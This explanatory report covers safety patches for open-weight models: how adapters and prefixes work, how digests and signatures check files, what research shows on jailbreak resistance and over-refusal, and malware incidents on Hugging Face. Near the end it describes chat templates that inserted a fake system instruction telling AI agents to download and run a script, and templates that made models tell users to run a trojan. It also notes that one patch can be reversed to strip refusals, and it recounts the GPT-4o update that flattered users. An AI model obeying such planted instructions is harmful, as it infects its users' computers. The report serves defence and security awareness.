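# Safety patches for open AI models: how users can check where they come from and what they do

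## What is a safety patch for an open model, and whom does a user trust by installing one?

A safety patch for an open-weight AI model is a downloadable set of parameters that a user adds to the model to remove or reduce a known unsafe behaviour. The publisher may be the model's developer, a university group, another company or a stranger.

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on a language model it downloaded last year. An employee notices that the assistant gives dangerous answers to some questions about medicines. The model's developer has moved on to a newer model and offers no fix for the old one. An account that nobody at the company recognises has posted a 40 MB "safety fix" for this problem on the public site where the company found the model. The company could install it with a few lines of code, but first it has to work out what it can learn about the file and whom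 it would have to trust about the rest.

### Open weights, base models and hubs

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that turn input text into output text. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download, run and change these weights. Most of these developers do not release the training code or data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so their models are not open source in the usual sense.

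People adapt such models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They often save the result as a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices per layer whose product the user adds to the existing weights. The model that a patch modifies is called its base model, and it is much larger than the patch. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a model with seven billion weights as about 13 GB. The company's 40 MB file would hold about 20 million numbers at two bytes each, half as many as the LoRA adapter that Arif and colleagues trained to make a model of that size less toxic.

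Users share models and adapters on model hubs, which are public sites for publishing and downloading them. The largest, Hugging Face, had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that users increasingly make their own adapters and fine-tuned models. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models alone. The "base model" on a company's server may therefore already be a version that someone other than the original developer has modified.

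Those modifications are one reason users need patches. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, compared adapters for professional fields such as medicine and law with versions of the same adapters also trained on safety examples. Harmful prompts succeeded 69.8% of the time with the plain adapters and 1.4% with the safety-trained ones. A practitioner who downloads a plain adapter gets no warning that it is less safe. Most users would probably see a smaller gap, because the study started from pre-trained models that had never been trained to refuse anything. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models already in circulation and found a smaller effect. Eight public variants of a small Llama model scored on average 4.9 points worse on safety than the developer's instruction-tuned version, while a Qwen family showed no average loss of safety.

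### Why the developer cannot repair the copies

A phone maker can fix millions of phones overnight because each phone regularly contacts the maker's servers for updates. A downloaded model is a file on the user's disk with no connection to its developer, so the developer can't update it remotely.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

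A hub can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual users, but copies remain on private disks and other sites. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Often the developer cannot even warn users because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, there is no central point after the download from which to see who is using the model or how.

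So safety patches are distributed as ordinary downloads, and anyone can offer one. For example, Microsoft's *HARC* is a pair of LoRA adapters, one for a Llama model from Meta and one for a Qwen model from Alibaba, trained to connect the model's internal representation of a request as harmful with refusing it. Microsoft is a third party, separate from both the developers of the base models and their users. The company in the example is also considering a patch from a third party, but one it doesn't know.

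### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short fingerprint that helps a user identify a file. A program computes it from the whole file, and any change to the file changes the digest. The digest has a fixed length, which is 64 characters with the common method SHA-256, whether the input is one word or a 13 GB model. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A user can compute the digest of the file they received and compare it with the one the maker published. If they match, the file is identical to the one used to compute the published digest. But an intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published digest, so the comparison is useful only if the published digest comes from another source.

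A signature ties a digest to a key. The maker keeps a private key secret and lets anyone have the matching public key. A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows the principle. Suppose the public key is the numbers 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the file's digest is 4.

- The maker raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. That is the signature.
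- The company cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the digest of the file it downloaded.
- If someone had altered the file so that its digest became 5, the two numbers would disagree and the check would fail.

Anyone can work out the 7 here, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. In current practice, the large number has more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored one of that size.

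A successful signature check shows that the holder of a particular private key approved these exact bytes, but not who that holder is. If the unknown account signs its safety fix, the company learns only that the unknown account signed it. Even if the user knows the maker, the file may still be unsafe. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a help page about dangerous model files, says that a signed upload "does **not** guarantee that your file is safe", though it does guarantee where the file came from.

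### Whom the user relies on

Anyone who installs a patch depends on at least five parties, and HARC has all of them.

- The base developer (Meta or Alibaba) trained the model underneath. Whatever flaws the patch does not address are still there.
- The patch maker (Microsoft) chose the training examples and decided what counts as a refusal. A malicious maker has a good deal of room. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that an adapter can change a model's behaviour without touching the base weights, which means that a user who checks only the base model's digest will find nothing wrong. Carelessness is enough to cause trouble too, as the adapters of Arazzi and colleagues show.
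- The hub (Hugging Face) stores the file, controls who can upload to which account and scans for malicious code. It describes its scanner as not fully reliable and leaves the final check to the user.
- The loading tool (PEFT, a software library for adapters) reads the file and puts its numbers into the right layers. This step carries a risk of its own. Pickle, a format that many model files use, can run commands on the user's computer as the file opens, before the model has produced a word.
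- The evaluator reports whether the patch works. For HARC, that is the makers: Chua and Wu (2026), in *HARC*, report that, compared with six other methods, it strikes the best balance between resisting attacks, keeping the model capable and keeping it usable.

Makers will naturally test their own work, and their results may well be right. A user who wants a second opinion can commission an evaluation or do one themselves. In *Atlas* (2025), a proposal for tracking how models are made, users, vendors and regulators all do the checking at times. But Dahlem and Vieira (2026) make the fair objection in *ServeGuard* that an outside audit under a confidentiality agreement moves the user's trust from the publisher to the auditor, and the user still cannot see what the auditor saw.

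### Three questions that need separate answers

Talk of a "trusted" or "verified" patch tends to run three questions together:

1. Integrity: did the file arrive unaltered?
2. Provenance: who made it, and how?
3. Behaviour: what does it do to the model?

A file can pass an integrity check even when its stated provenance is false. Git, the version-control system used by many hubs and code sites, lets people enter any name as the author of a change. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user who publishes changes as Elon Musk, with a link to Musk's profile on the code site GitHub. Anyone who downloads that file gets exactly what the impostor uploaded, so the digests match. An integrity check also doesn't show how a model will behave. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype that ties a running model to a verified file, with the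 caveat that this "does not yet capture why a model behaves as it does". The documentation of Dell Enterprise Hub, a service that supplies companies with ready-to-run models, also treats file integrity and model safety separately, with a command for comparing digests in one place and a separate heading for safety.

Knowing who made an update does not guarantee that it behaves well. OpenAI's GPT-4o update came straight from the developer and still encouraged self-harm. A reputable name also does not guarantee that a file is the one the developer released, since an attacker may have replaced it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) list such replacements among the risks of open models in *Position*, a paper on the supply chain of machine-learning models, and say that real attacks have already exploited some of the risks on their list.

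Users can measure a model's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its provenance. Han and Takahashi tested their public variants on 15 benchmarks. One variant of the small Llama model scored 14 points worse on safety than the developer's version, and another scored 6 points better. These scores help a user choose between the two, but nobody could infer from them who trained either model or on what data. The scores don't establish integrity either, because files on a hub change (Microsoft's HARC page listed 16 recorded changes) and a score holds only for the version tested. It also holds only for the kinds of prompt tried. Dahlem and Vieira point out that benchmark results give no information about a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the attacker's chosen trigger.

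### Source code and numbers

The 40 MB file resembles the third-party patches that software users have installed for decades, but it is harder to inspect.

Suppose a payment form accepts negative amounts, and a programmer fixes it by changing one line so that the form rejects any amount below zero. A reviewer can compare the old line with the new one and see what the patch does and that it does nothing else. A reviewer who makes the same comparison for the safety fix sees 20 million decimal fractions, and no single one of them is the change about medicines. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) states that such changes are "not generally interpretable". The next best thing to read would be the training examples, but Goel and colleagues add that makers often do not publish them, or there are too many to go through.

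Researchers can partly determine how fine-tuning has changed a model. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its changes in plain language, and the descriptions were accurate in two small-scale trials. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models assign to each possible next word, then ranks the words that fine-tuning made more likely. Both methods summarise the change, so they may omit a behaviour that an attacker deliberately hid.

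The comparison somewhat overstates how closely people check software. Most people install compiled programs without seeing the source, and plenty of published code has had no careful reader besides its author. Still, a sceptical outsider can read source code and show others the line that is wrong. A file in a format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, does have one advantage over software, which is that it cannot run commands when it opens. Any harm has to come through what the model writes or what its owner allows it to do.

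The Hugging Face repository *SafetyAdapter Scorecard*, for example, presents an adapter for "safety-sensitive assistant settings", with loading instructions and a warning to test it before production use. Its licensing paragraph describes the files as "dummy checkpoint artifacts" for benchmark use. The page recorded 84 downloads in a month. Users had to read as far as the licensing paragraph to learn that the adapter was a placeholder, whereas a programmer who opened a placeholder function would normally recognise it at once.

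## How do safety patches work, and how much do they repair?

A safety patch either adds something to a model's input or changes its weights. In the best published tests, patches cut the share of harmful requests that a model answers from about 70% to zero. The gains on models already in circulation are much smaller. Many of the tests also leave out harmless requests, so they would not detect a model that refuses too much. Most of these patches are still research prototypes.

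### Four forms

A language model first turns each token, a short piece of text, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A prompt becomes a matrix E with one row per token. A policy prefix is another matrix, P, with rows of the same length. The model takes [P; E] as input, which is the rows of P followed by the rows of E. The prefix works like an instruction at the top of every prompt, except that training sets its numbers directly and they don't have to match any words.

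Such a patch is tiny. Arif and colleagues used 50 rows of 4,096 numbers each, matching the embedding size of Llama-2-7B. These 204,800 numbers equal about 0.003% of the model's seven billion parameters and take up about 0.4 MB at 16 bits each. The paper gives the file size as 4.71 MB, but the numbers would need only 0.8 MB even at 32 bits each, so most of the file must be something else.

Each layer of a model multiplies its input by several weight matrices, and a LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. B is then 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is a small number called the rank. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. BA is the same size as W, so the adapter can change every weight, but each row of BA must be a combination of the 16 rows of A. For a whole model of this size, a rank-16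 adapter has about 40 million numbers. The unknown account's "safety fix" has half as many, so it could be a rank-8 adapter.

A weight difference has one number for every weight in the model. It is attractive because a maker can measure it on one model and add it to another with the same layout. In the usual method, described in *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the maker trains a deliberately unsafe copy of a safe model, subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, and adds the result to the model that needs repair.

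W(repaired) = W(user's model) + λ × (W(safe) − W(unsafe))

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the safe model, 0.44 in the unsafe copy and 0.47 in the user's model. The safe and unsafe weights differ by 0.06. Adding all of that difference to the user's weight (λ = 1) gives 0.53, and adding half of it (λ = 0.5) gives 0.50. This method assumes that the difference between the safe model and its unsafe copy will also make the user's model safer.

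The last form is a fully retrained copy. The maker trains the model further, letting any of the weights change, and publishes the full set. The user replaces the old model with it.

| Form | What the model computes with | Size for 7 billion weights at 16 bits | How a user undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prefix, 50 rows | [P; E] in place of E | 0.4 MB | Stop adding the prefix |
| LoRA adapter, rank 16 | W + BA | 80 MB | Unload the adapter |
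| Weight difference | W + λΔW | about 13 GB uncompressed | Subtract it, or reload the old weights |
| Retrained copy | New weights throughout | about 13 GB | Reinstall the old model |

### A vendor's prefix for an old model

Arif and colleagues consider a vendor whose customers run an old model with a known fault. The vendor can use a safer model but can't send it to them, perhaps because it is too large for their devices or because another company offers it only as an online service. So the vendor trains a prefix that makes the old model behave more like the safer one, and sends customers the prefix.

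Training takes two stages.

1. Imitation. The safer model answers a set of prompts. Training adjusts the prefix until the old model is likely to give the same answers.
2. Preference. Each prompt now comes with two answers, a good one from the safer model and a bad one from the old model. Training rewards the prefix for making the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

The second stage uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair it computes

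r = log(p₊(good) / p(good)) − log(p₊(bad) / p(bad))

where p is an answer's probability under the old model and p₊ its probability once the prefix is in place. If the prefix doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, r is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Training pushes r upwards. The researchers threw out pairs that would teach little. For toxicity, scored from 0 to 1, they kept a pair only if the good answer scored 0.5 or less and the bad one scored more than 0.3 higher.

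Both stages mattered. Imitation alone barely changed toxicity, while preference training alone reduced it but made the text less fluent. The toxicity prefix needed 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of GPU time.

Arif and colleagues tested prefixes for three faults: toxic text, gendered assumptions about people, and compliance with harmful requests. They also tried telling the model in words to behave safely. The figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

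| Fault and model | Old model | With a written instruction | With the prefix | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts with at least one toxic answer in 25** | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| **Sentences containing gendered words** | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 29 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 31 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
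| Vicuna-13B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| **Harmful requests answered** | | | | |
| Gemma2-9B | 68.0 | 40.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0 | 28.1 | 0 | 0 |

The prefix does more than a written instruction, and the toxicity prefixes also worked on a second set of prompts not used in training, where the toxic rate for Llama-2-7B fell from 84.2% to 5.8%. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because two tables in the same paper give different results for what seems to be the same toxicity test on Llama-2-7B. With the prefix, 12.5% of prompts get a toxic answer in the first table and 43% in the other.

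The result on gender looks weaker on a second measure. Besides counting gendered words, the researchers measured how unevenly the model splits its probability between female and male words when it chooses the next one. For Vicuna-13B, that score hardly moved, from 0.45 to 0.43, although the gendered words had disappeared. The sample outputs suggest that "he" and "she" can disappear partly because the model falls back on stock text. Given one prompt about a friend who likes the colour grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, the patched Vicuna-7B continued both with almost the same sentences about a "very social and outgoing" person.

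The perfect scores on harmful requests also need careful interpretation, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the "old" models in that test to be compliant, so they started from a worse position than a typical chat model. The patched models also resisted three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that had worked every time on the unpatched models. But the paper reports no test on harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would also get a perfect score of zero.

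The models mostly kept their general knowledge after the toxicity patch. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 66.0% to 65.9%. Aya-23-8B's score fell further, from 49.4% to 44.0%.

A third party could also make such a prefix, even for a model its developer has abandoned, because the method needs only written answers from a safer model. That model may belong to a different family. When Aya-23 supplied the answers for Llama-2, the patched model was less toxic than when a safer Llama-2 supplied them.

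### Adapters trained to refuse

Arif and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on the same toxicity data. It reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. An adapter changes the model's processing at every layer, so it has more capacity to change behaviour. Most later work uses LoRA adapters.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested how well a plain adapter works as a safety patch. They trained it only on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 40.1% to 7.8% on one set of jailbreaks and from about 35% to about 1% on two others. MMLU fell from 70.4% to 69.5% and a maths test from 71.2% to 70.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on the first set fell from 18.3% to 0.5%, with similarly small losses in capability.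 Mistral-7B's MMLU score fell more, from 56.8% to 53.4%.

Retraining all the weights is the most thorough form of patch, but it also has the most potential to break something else. With the same 4,000 examples, the results were much worse. Llama-3.1-8B resisted nearly every jailbreak, but its MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, and the researchers found that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. Mixing in 12,000 general examples brought the MMLU score back up but let 15.3% of the first set of jailbreaks through again.

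Mou and colleagues offer an explanation for the adapter's advantage. A weight matrix responds strongly to some input directions and weakly to others. The researchers compared the main directions of the original matrices with those of the change each method made, on a scale where zero means no overlap. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full retraining. A change that acts on directions the model hardly uses should not affect its other abilities. This explanation fits the results, although the comparison covered only the eight strongest directions in each matrix.

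The same study simulated a series of updates. The researchers split 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time, as a maker might when new attacks appear. The attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while its conversation score dropped from 7.43 to 7.16 out of 10.

### One patch for many fine-tuned models

Mou and colleagues trained and tested each adapter on the same model. But many users run a version that someone else has fine-tuned, and a patch maker can't train a separate patch for each one. A useful patch therefore has to work on models its maker has never seen.

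Researchers disagree about whether the same safety patch can work for different adapters. Arazzi and colleagues argue that a medical adapter and a legal adapter need different corrections, so no single correction will suit both, but several other groups have built reusable patches.

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, start with a safe model and a lightly damaged copy of it. They train a LoRA adapter that makes the damaged copy imitate the safe one, then keep only the layers that react more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. To fit the adapter to a new fine-tuned model, they leave its matrices as they are and adjust one number per layer, α, which sets how strongly the adapter acts there:

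W(repaired) = W(fine-tuned) + α × BA

They tried this on five models, each fine-tuned for four tasks such as sorting news articles. Fine-tuning had raised the attack success rate by 7.7 points on average, and the adapter lowered it by 11.5 points, to slightly below its level before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the tasks never fell by more than 1.2 points. But the benefit varied a good deal. After training on film reviews, Llama-3-8B still answered 47.9% of the prompts in one set of harmful prompts with the adapter, compared with 49.5% without it. Users also can't simply download the patch and switch it on, because setting α requires a few harmful prompts and safe answers from the model's own field.

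TRACE removes that last step. Li and colleagues train one adapter per base model by repeatedly damaging the model and repairing it:

1. They fine-tune the model a little on harmful and ordinary examples, which makes it slightly less safe.
2. They freeze the model and train the adapter to restore refusals while keeping the ordinary answers intact.
3. They return to the first step with the damaged model and continue.

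The adapter therefore learns to work at many levels of damage. After simulated malicious users fine-tuned two models on harmful data, only 2% to 18% of the models' answers to harmful questions were safe. The adapter raised that share to 100%. When the users mixed harmful data with a real task, at least 94% of answers were safe with the adapter, and accuracy on the task stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched model's. By comparison, turning up the strength of RESTA, a method that uses an ordinary weight difference, raised the safe share from 10.5% to 74.4% on a malicious user's model but cut a benign user's task score from 50.4% to 6.3%.

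These are the strongest results for a reusable patch, but they come from a different setting. TRACE is meant for companies that use their own servers to fine-tune models for customers, who receive neither the weights nor the patch. The test questions were also plainly harmful. Li and colleagues leave to future work both borderline requests and attackers who adapt to the patch.

Han and Takahashi came closer to the company's situation, because they patched public models that other people had fine-tuned. Their patch needs no training. They run the developer's safe model on harmful and harmless prompts, average its internal state for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that roughly represents "this request is harmful". The patch is a rank-1 adapter:

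W(repaired) = W + λ × v(vᵀW)

For any input, this multiplies the part of the matrix's output along v by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.2, the setting used for the small models, that part becomes 20% stronger. Finding the directions took a minute or two on one GPU, and the same adapter then fits every model built on that base.

Patching raised the average safety score of eight variants of a small Llama model from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, above the 55.8 scored by the developer's own version. The average over safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability rose by only 2.3 points, and it fell for three of the eight variants. On four variants of a larger, eight-billion-weight Llama model, safety improved by 1.3 points. These figures are approximate, because three AI judges labelled each answer and all three gave the same label only 22.4% of the time. For some groups of models, using one judge's labels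 instead of the majority's would have turned the safety gain into a loss.

How well a patch works seems to depend heavily on the model underneath it, so a good result on one base model is weak evidence that the patch will work on another. On Han and Takahashi's small Llama variants, RESTA improved safety by 5.9 points with almost no downside. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tried RESTA on a Llama model that they had damaged with unsafe training data. It cut the attack success rate from 60.6% to 5.2%, but left the model worse at following instructions than before any fine-tuning. Another method they tested, SafeLoRA, left the rate at 62.1% on that model but brought it down to 4.0% on a Gemma model.

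### Repairs that people have published

SafePatching, an early safety-patching method from 2024, made two patches from the same harmful data, one to strengthen refusals and one to reduce over-refusal. It then merged both into the model.

Some third parties have published repairs that anyone can download, usually as full weights. In 2025 Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a copy of the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, retrained to answer questions on topics the original avoided and to produce less harmful content. The same year, academic researchers released the RealSafe-R1 models, versions of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models retrained to refuse dangerous requests. The research group BatsResearch has published less toxic versions of several models, which Arif and colleagues used as the "safer models" in their toxicity tests. Making the Llama-2 version took about 96 GPU-hours. Microsoft's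 HARC adapters, from 2026, are a smaller repair.

Safety patching is still mostly a research proposal, and each of these releases is a one-off. There seems to be no regular place where a user can look up a model, see its known faults and get a maintained fix. Han and Takahashi propose something close, a library with one adapter for each model family, but they plan to release their own adapters in stages because of the risk of misuse.

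### Where honest patches fall short

Even a patch from a careful, well-meaning maker can make a model less useful. The most common side effect is over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. If one of the company's customers asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets, a patch against dangerous medical answers could make the assistant decline to answer. On a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, Han and Takahashi's patch improved safety by 5.6 points but worsened the over-refusal score by 7.6. An older way of computing the direction improved a smaller Qwen model's protection against cyber misuse by 26.8 points but worsened its over-refusal score by 21.8. The harmless prompts used to compute the direction also affect over-refusal. One variant had lost 4.8 points on over-refusal, and switching those prompts to everyday instructions turned the loss into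 a gain of 1.2.

Protection against new attacks is hard to judge from these studies. Han and Takahashi made and tested their patch with prompts from the same benchmarks, so their scores are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar prompts. Neither they nor Mou and colleagues tested against attackers who adjust their prompts to the patched model. Arif and colleagues included such an attacker but gave it only five attempts per request.

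Patches for different faults can also undo each other. Arif and colleagues describe their prefixes as "composable", but their own experiments point the other way. The toxicity prefix on its own left 43% of prompts with a toxic answer. The researchers then tried several ways of adding protection against gender bias:

- Averaging the two prefixes left 100% of prompts with a toxic answer, as bad as no patch at all.
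- Training a second prefix on top of the first left 83%.
- Training the same prefix further, with some of the toxicity examples mixed back in, left 58%.

Adding a third fault, harmful requests, raised the toxic rate to between 85% and 99%, depending on the method. A user who installs two good patches should therefore expect to test the combination as if it were a new patch. Successive updates worked better for Mou and colleagues, but all of their updates addressed the same fault.

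Further fine-tuning can undo a repair. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 20,000 examples, 1,000 of them unsafe, its attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 60.6%. This damaged the developer's own safety training, and a patch would probably be no sturdier. They then edited the new adapter. They compared the developer's safe model with the version from before its safety training, kept the part of the adapter that lines up with that difference, and shrank the rest. The attack success rate fell to 1.7%, and the model kept more than half of its improvement in following instructions. But their test counted any answer containing a typical refusal phrase as safe, without judging whether the content was harmful. A company that retrains its assistant every few months would have to repair and test it again each time.

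Finally, a patch does not restrain the company or anyone else who downloads the model, because they can leave out the prefix, unload the adapter or go back to the old weights. It protects the company's customers, who can only send messages to the assistant. The files for some patches can also be used to weaken a model's refusals instead of strengthening them. In Han and Takahashi's formula, for example, setting λ to −1 multiplies the "harmful request" signal by zero.

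## What attacks have already reached users through model hubs?

Attackers have used model hubs to spread password stealers, remote-control programs and cryptocurrency miners. In the known cases, the harm came from code or text packaged with a model, not from a backdoor in the weights. The closest case so far to a fake safety patch is a counterfeit privacy tool that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026.

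### The fake Privacy Filter

OpenAI publishes a model called Privacy Filter for protecting personal data. An account named Open-OSS, which had no connection to OpenAI, uploaded a repository (a hub's term for a folder of model files) under the same name. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a report by the security company HiddenLayer, the impostor copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The only difference was that the copy told users to run a start-up file after downloading.

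On a Windows computer, that file set off the following steps:

1. It printed fake training output, so that it looked like an ordinary model loader.
2. It called a function whose name suggested a check of the file's integrity. The function fetched an instruction from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window.
3. The instruction downloaded a program that collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker.

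The attacker could change the malware at any time by editing the text on the other site. The repository's files would stay the same, so a user who compared their digests would not detect the change.

The repository reached first place in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody knows how many people ran the file, but genuine users would have seen the repository at the top of the list. Hugging Face removed it after the report. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with almost the same loader. Another account had uploaded them two weeks earlier, under names that included Qwen and DeepSeek.

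The company with the unsafe customer-service assistant could fall for the same trick. It would see a familiar name, an accurate description and hundreds of likes, all of which a stranger can copy or buy.

### What a repository holds besides weights

Some models need their own Python code to load. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, will run this code if the user switches on a setting that permits it, so a user who does this for an unknown model is running a stranger's code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call this a critical security concern and examine it on several hubs, including the Chinese site ModelScope.

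The configuration is a short text file that describes the model to the loading library. It can also direct the library to a code file in the same repository, which should run only with the user's permission. In June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026), let a configuration file run an attacker's code even when the user had refused to allow any. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x.

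A pickle file can run an attacker's commands without a separate code file. Rapid7, another security company, found attackers using pickle-based models on Hugging Face to install trojans, which are programs that let someone else control the computer. Newer versions of PyTorch, the library that reads most of these files, block such commands by default.

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single piece of text a chat model reads. It marks which parts come from the user and which from the model. It can also insert sentences that never appear in the chat window. If a template adds "recommend brand X" to every question, the user sees only their question and an answer that recommends brand X.

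Finally, a file can contain data that no program is supposed to read. A GGUF file, the usual format for running models on a personal computer, begins with a table that lists where each tensor (a block of weights) starts and ends. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that the common programs read only those ranges. So an attacker can attach a whole program after the last tensor, and the model will work as usual.

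| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can opening the file run commands? | Yes, unless the loader blocks them | No | Not by design |
| Where is the chat template? | In a separate file | In a separate file | Inside the model file |
| Can someone hide a program after the weights? | The file can carry commands in any case | No, the loader rejects a file with surplus bytes | Yes |

Safetensors is the safest of the three, but its protection covers only the safetensors file. The template and the configuration are separate files in the same repository, and Düzgün points out that an attacker can tamper with a safetensors model's template just as easily. If the unknown account's 40 MB fix is a safetensors adapter, the company can avoid most of these problems by downloading only that file and its configuration, and keeping the chat template it already uses. An adapter's configuration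 is short enough to read in a minute.

### A model that changed after upload

Malspark, the security project behind Düzgün's report, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. Users had downloaded these models 2,428 times by the next day.

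That is about one repository in 650,000, but the scan seems to have checked mainly for tampered templates and hidden data in GGUF files. Such a scan would miss a repository like the fake Privacy Filter, where the malicious part was a separate script.

Two of the five models came from a new account called Mir2k. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) and Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, give the sequence:

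- On 22 November the account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and carried the names of models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B.
- On 22 and 24 November it uploaded two "uncensored" models. Both already had a trojan after the last tensor, but their chat templates were clean.
- On 26 November it replaced the templates. The new ones told the model to begin every answer with a line for the user to run on their computer. Anyone who did so extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

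The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam footage, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. The two models had 1,946 downloads between them.

A careful user who tried one of these models on 24 November would have found nothing odd in its answers. A colleague who downloaded it on their recommendation two days later might have received the version with the new template. The usual precaution is to record the digest of the version tested and install only that version. This would have kept out the new template but not the trojan, which was also in the earlier file.

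The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands on a computer. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", as in "What is your refund policy?", the models' template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands, so a customer-service chatbot would have been in less danger than a programmer's assistant. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

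Düzgün's report has more than 2,400 victims in its title, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Most of the downloaders may never have run the suspicious line. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. That same day, Cornelißen found one of the files on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads under a different name. Its SHA-256 digest was identical to the one Malspark had published, which proved that it was the same file, since renaming a file does not change its digest.

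In July 2025, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack that hides instructions in GGUF templates. Malspark found this attack in use 16 months later.

### Fake models aimed at servers

Other attackers wanted the powerful computers that companies use to run models. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports more than 32,000 downloads in total, including 28,412 of a single repository. In place of a model, that repository held a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Some versions also let the attacker control the server remotely.

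The victims of these attacks had allowed the model to run its own code, so the attacker did not need to exploit a flaw. The script started before any weights would have loaded. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker earned about $5,000. In one case nine machines, apparently in the same cluster, began mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

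Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. One copy of the most popular fake was still online when Antipov wrote.

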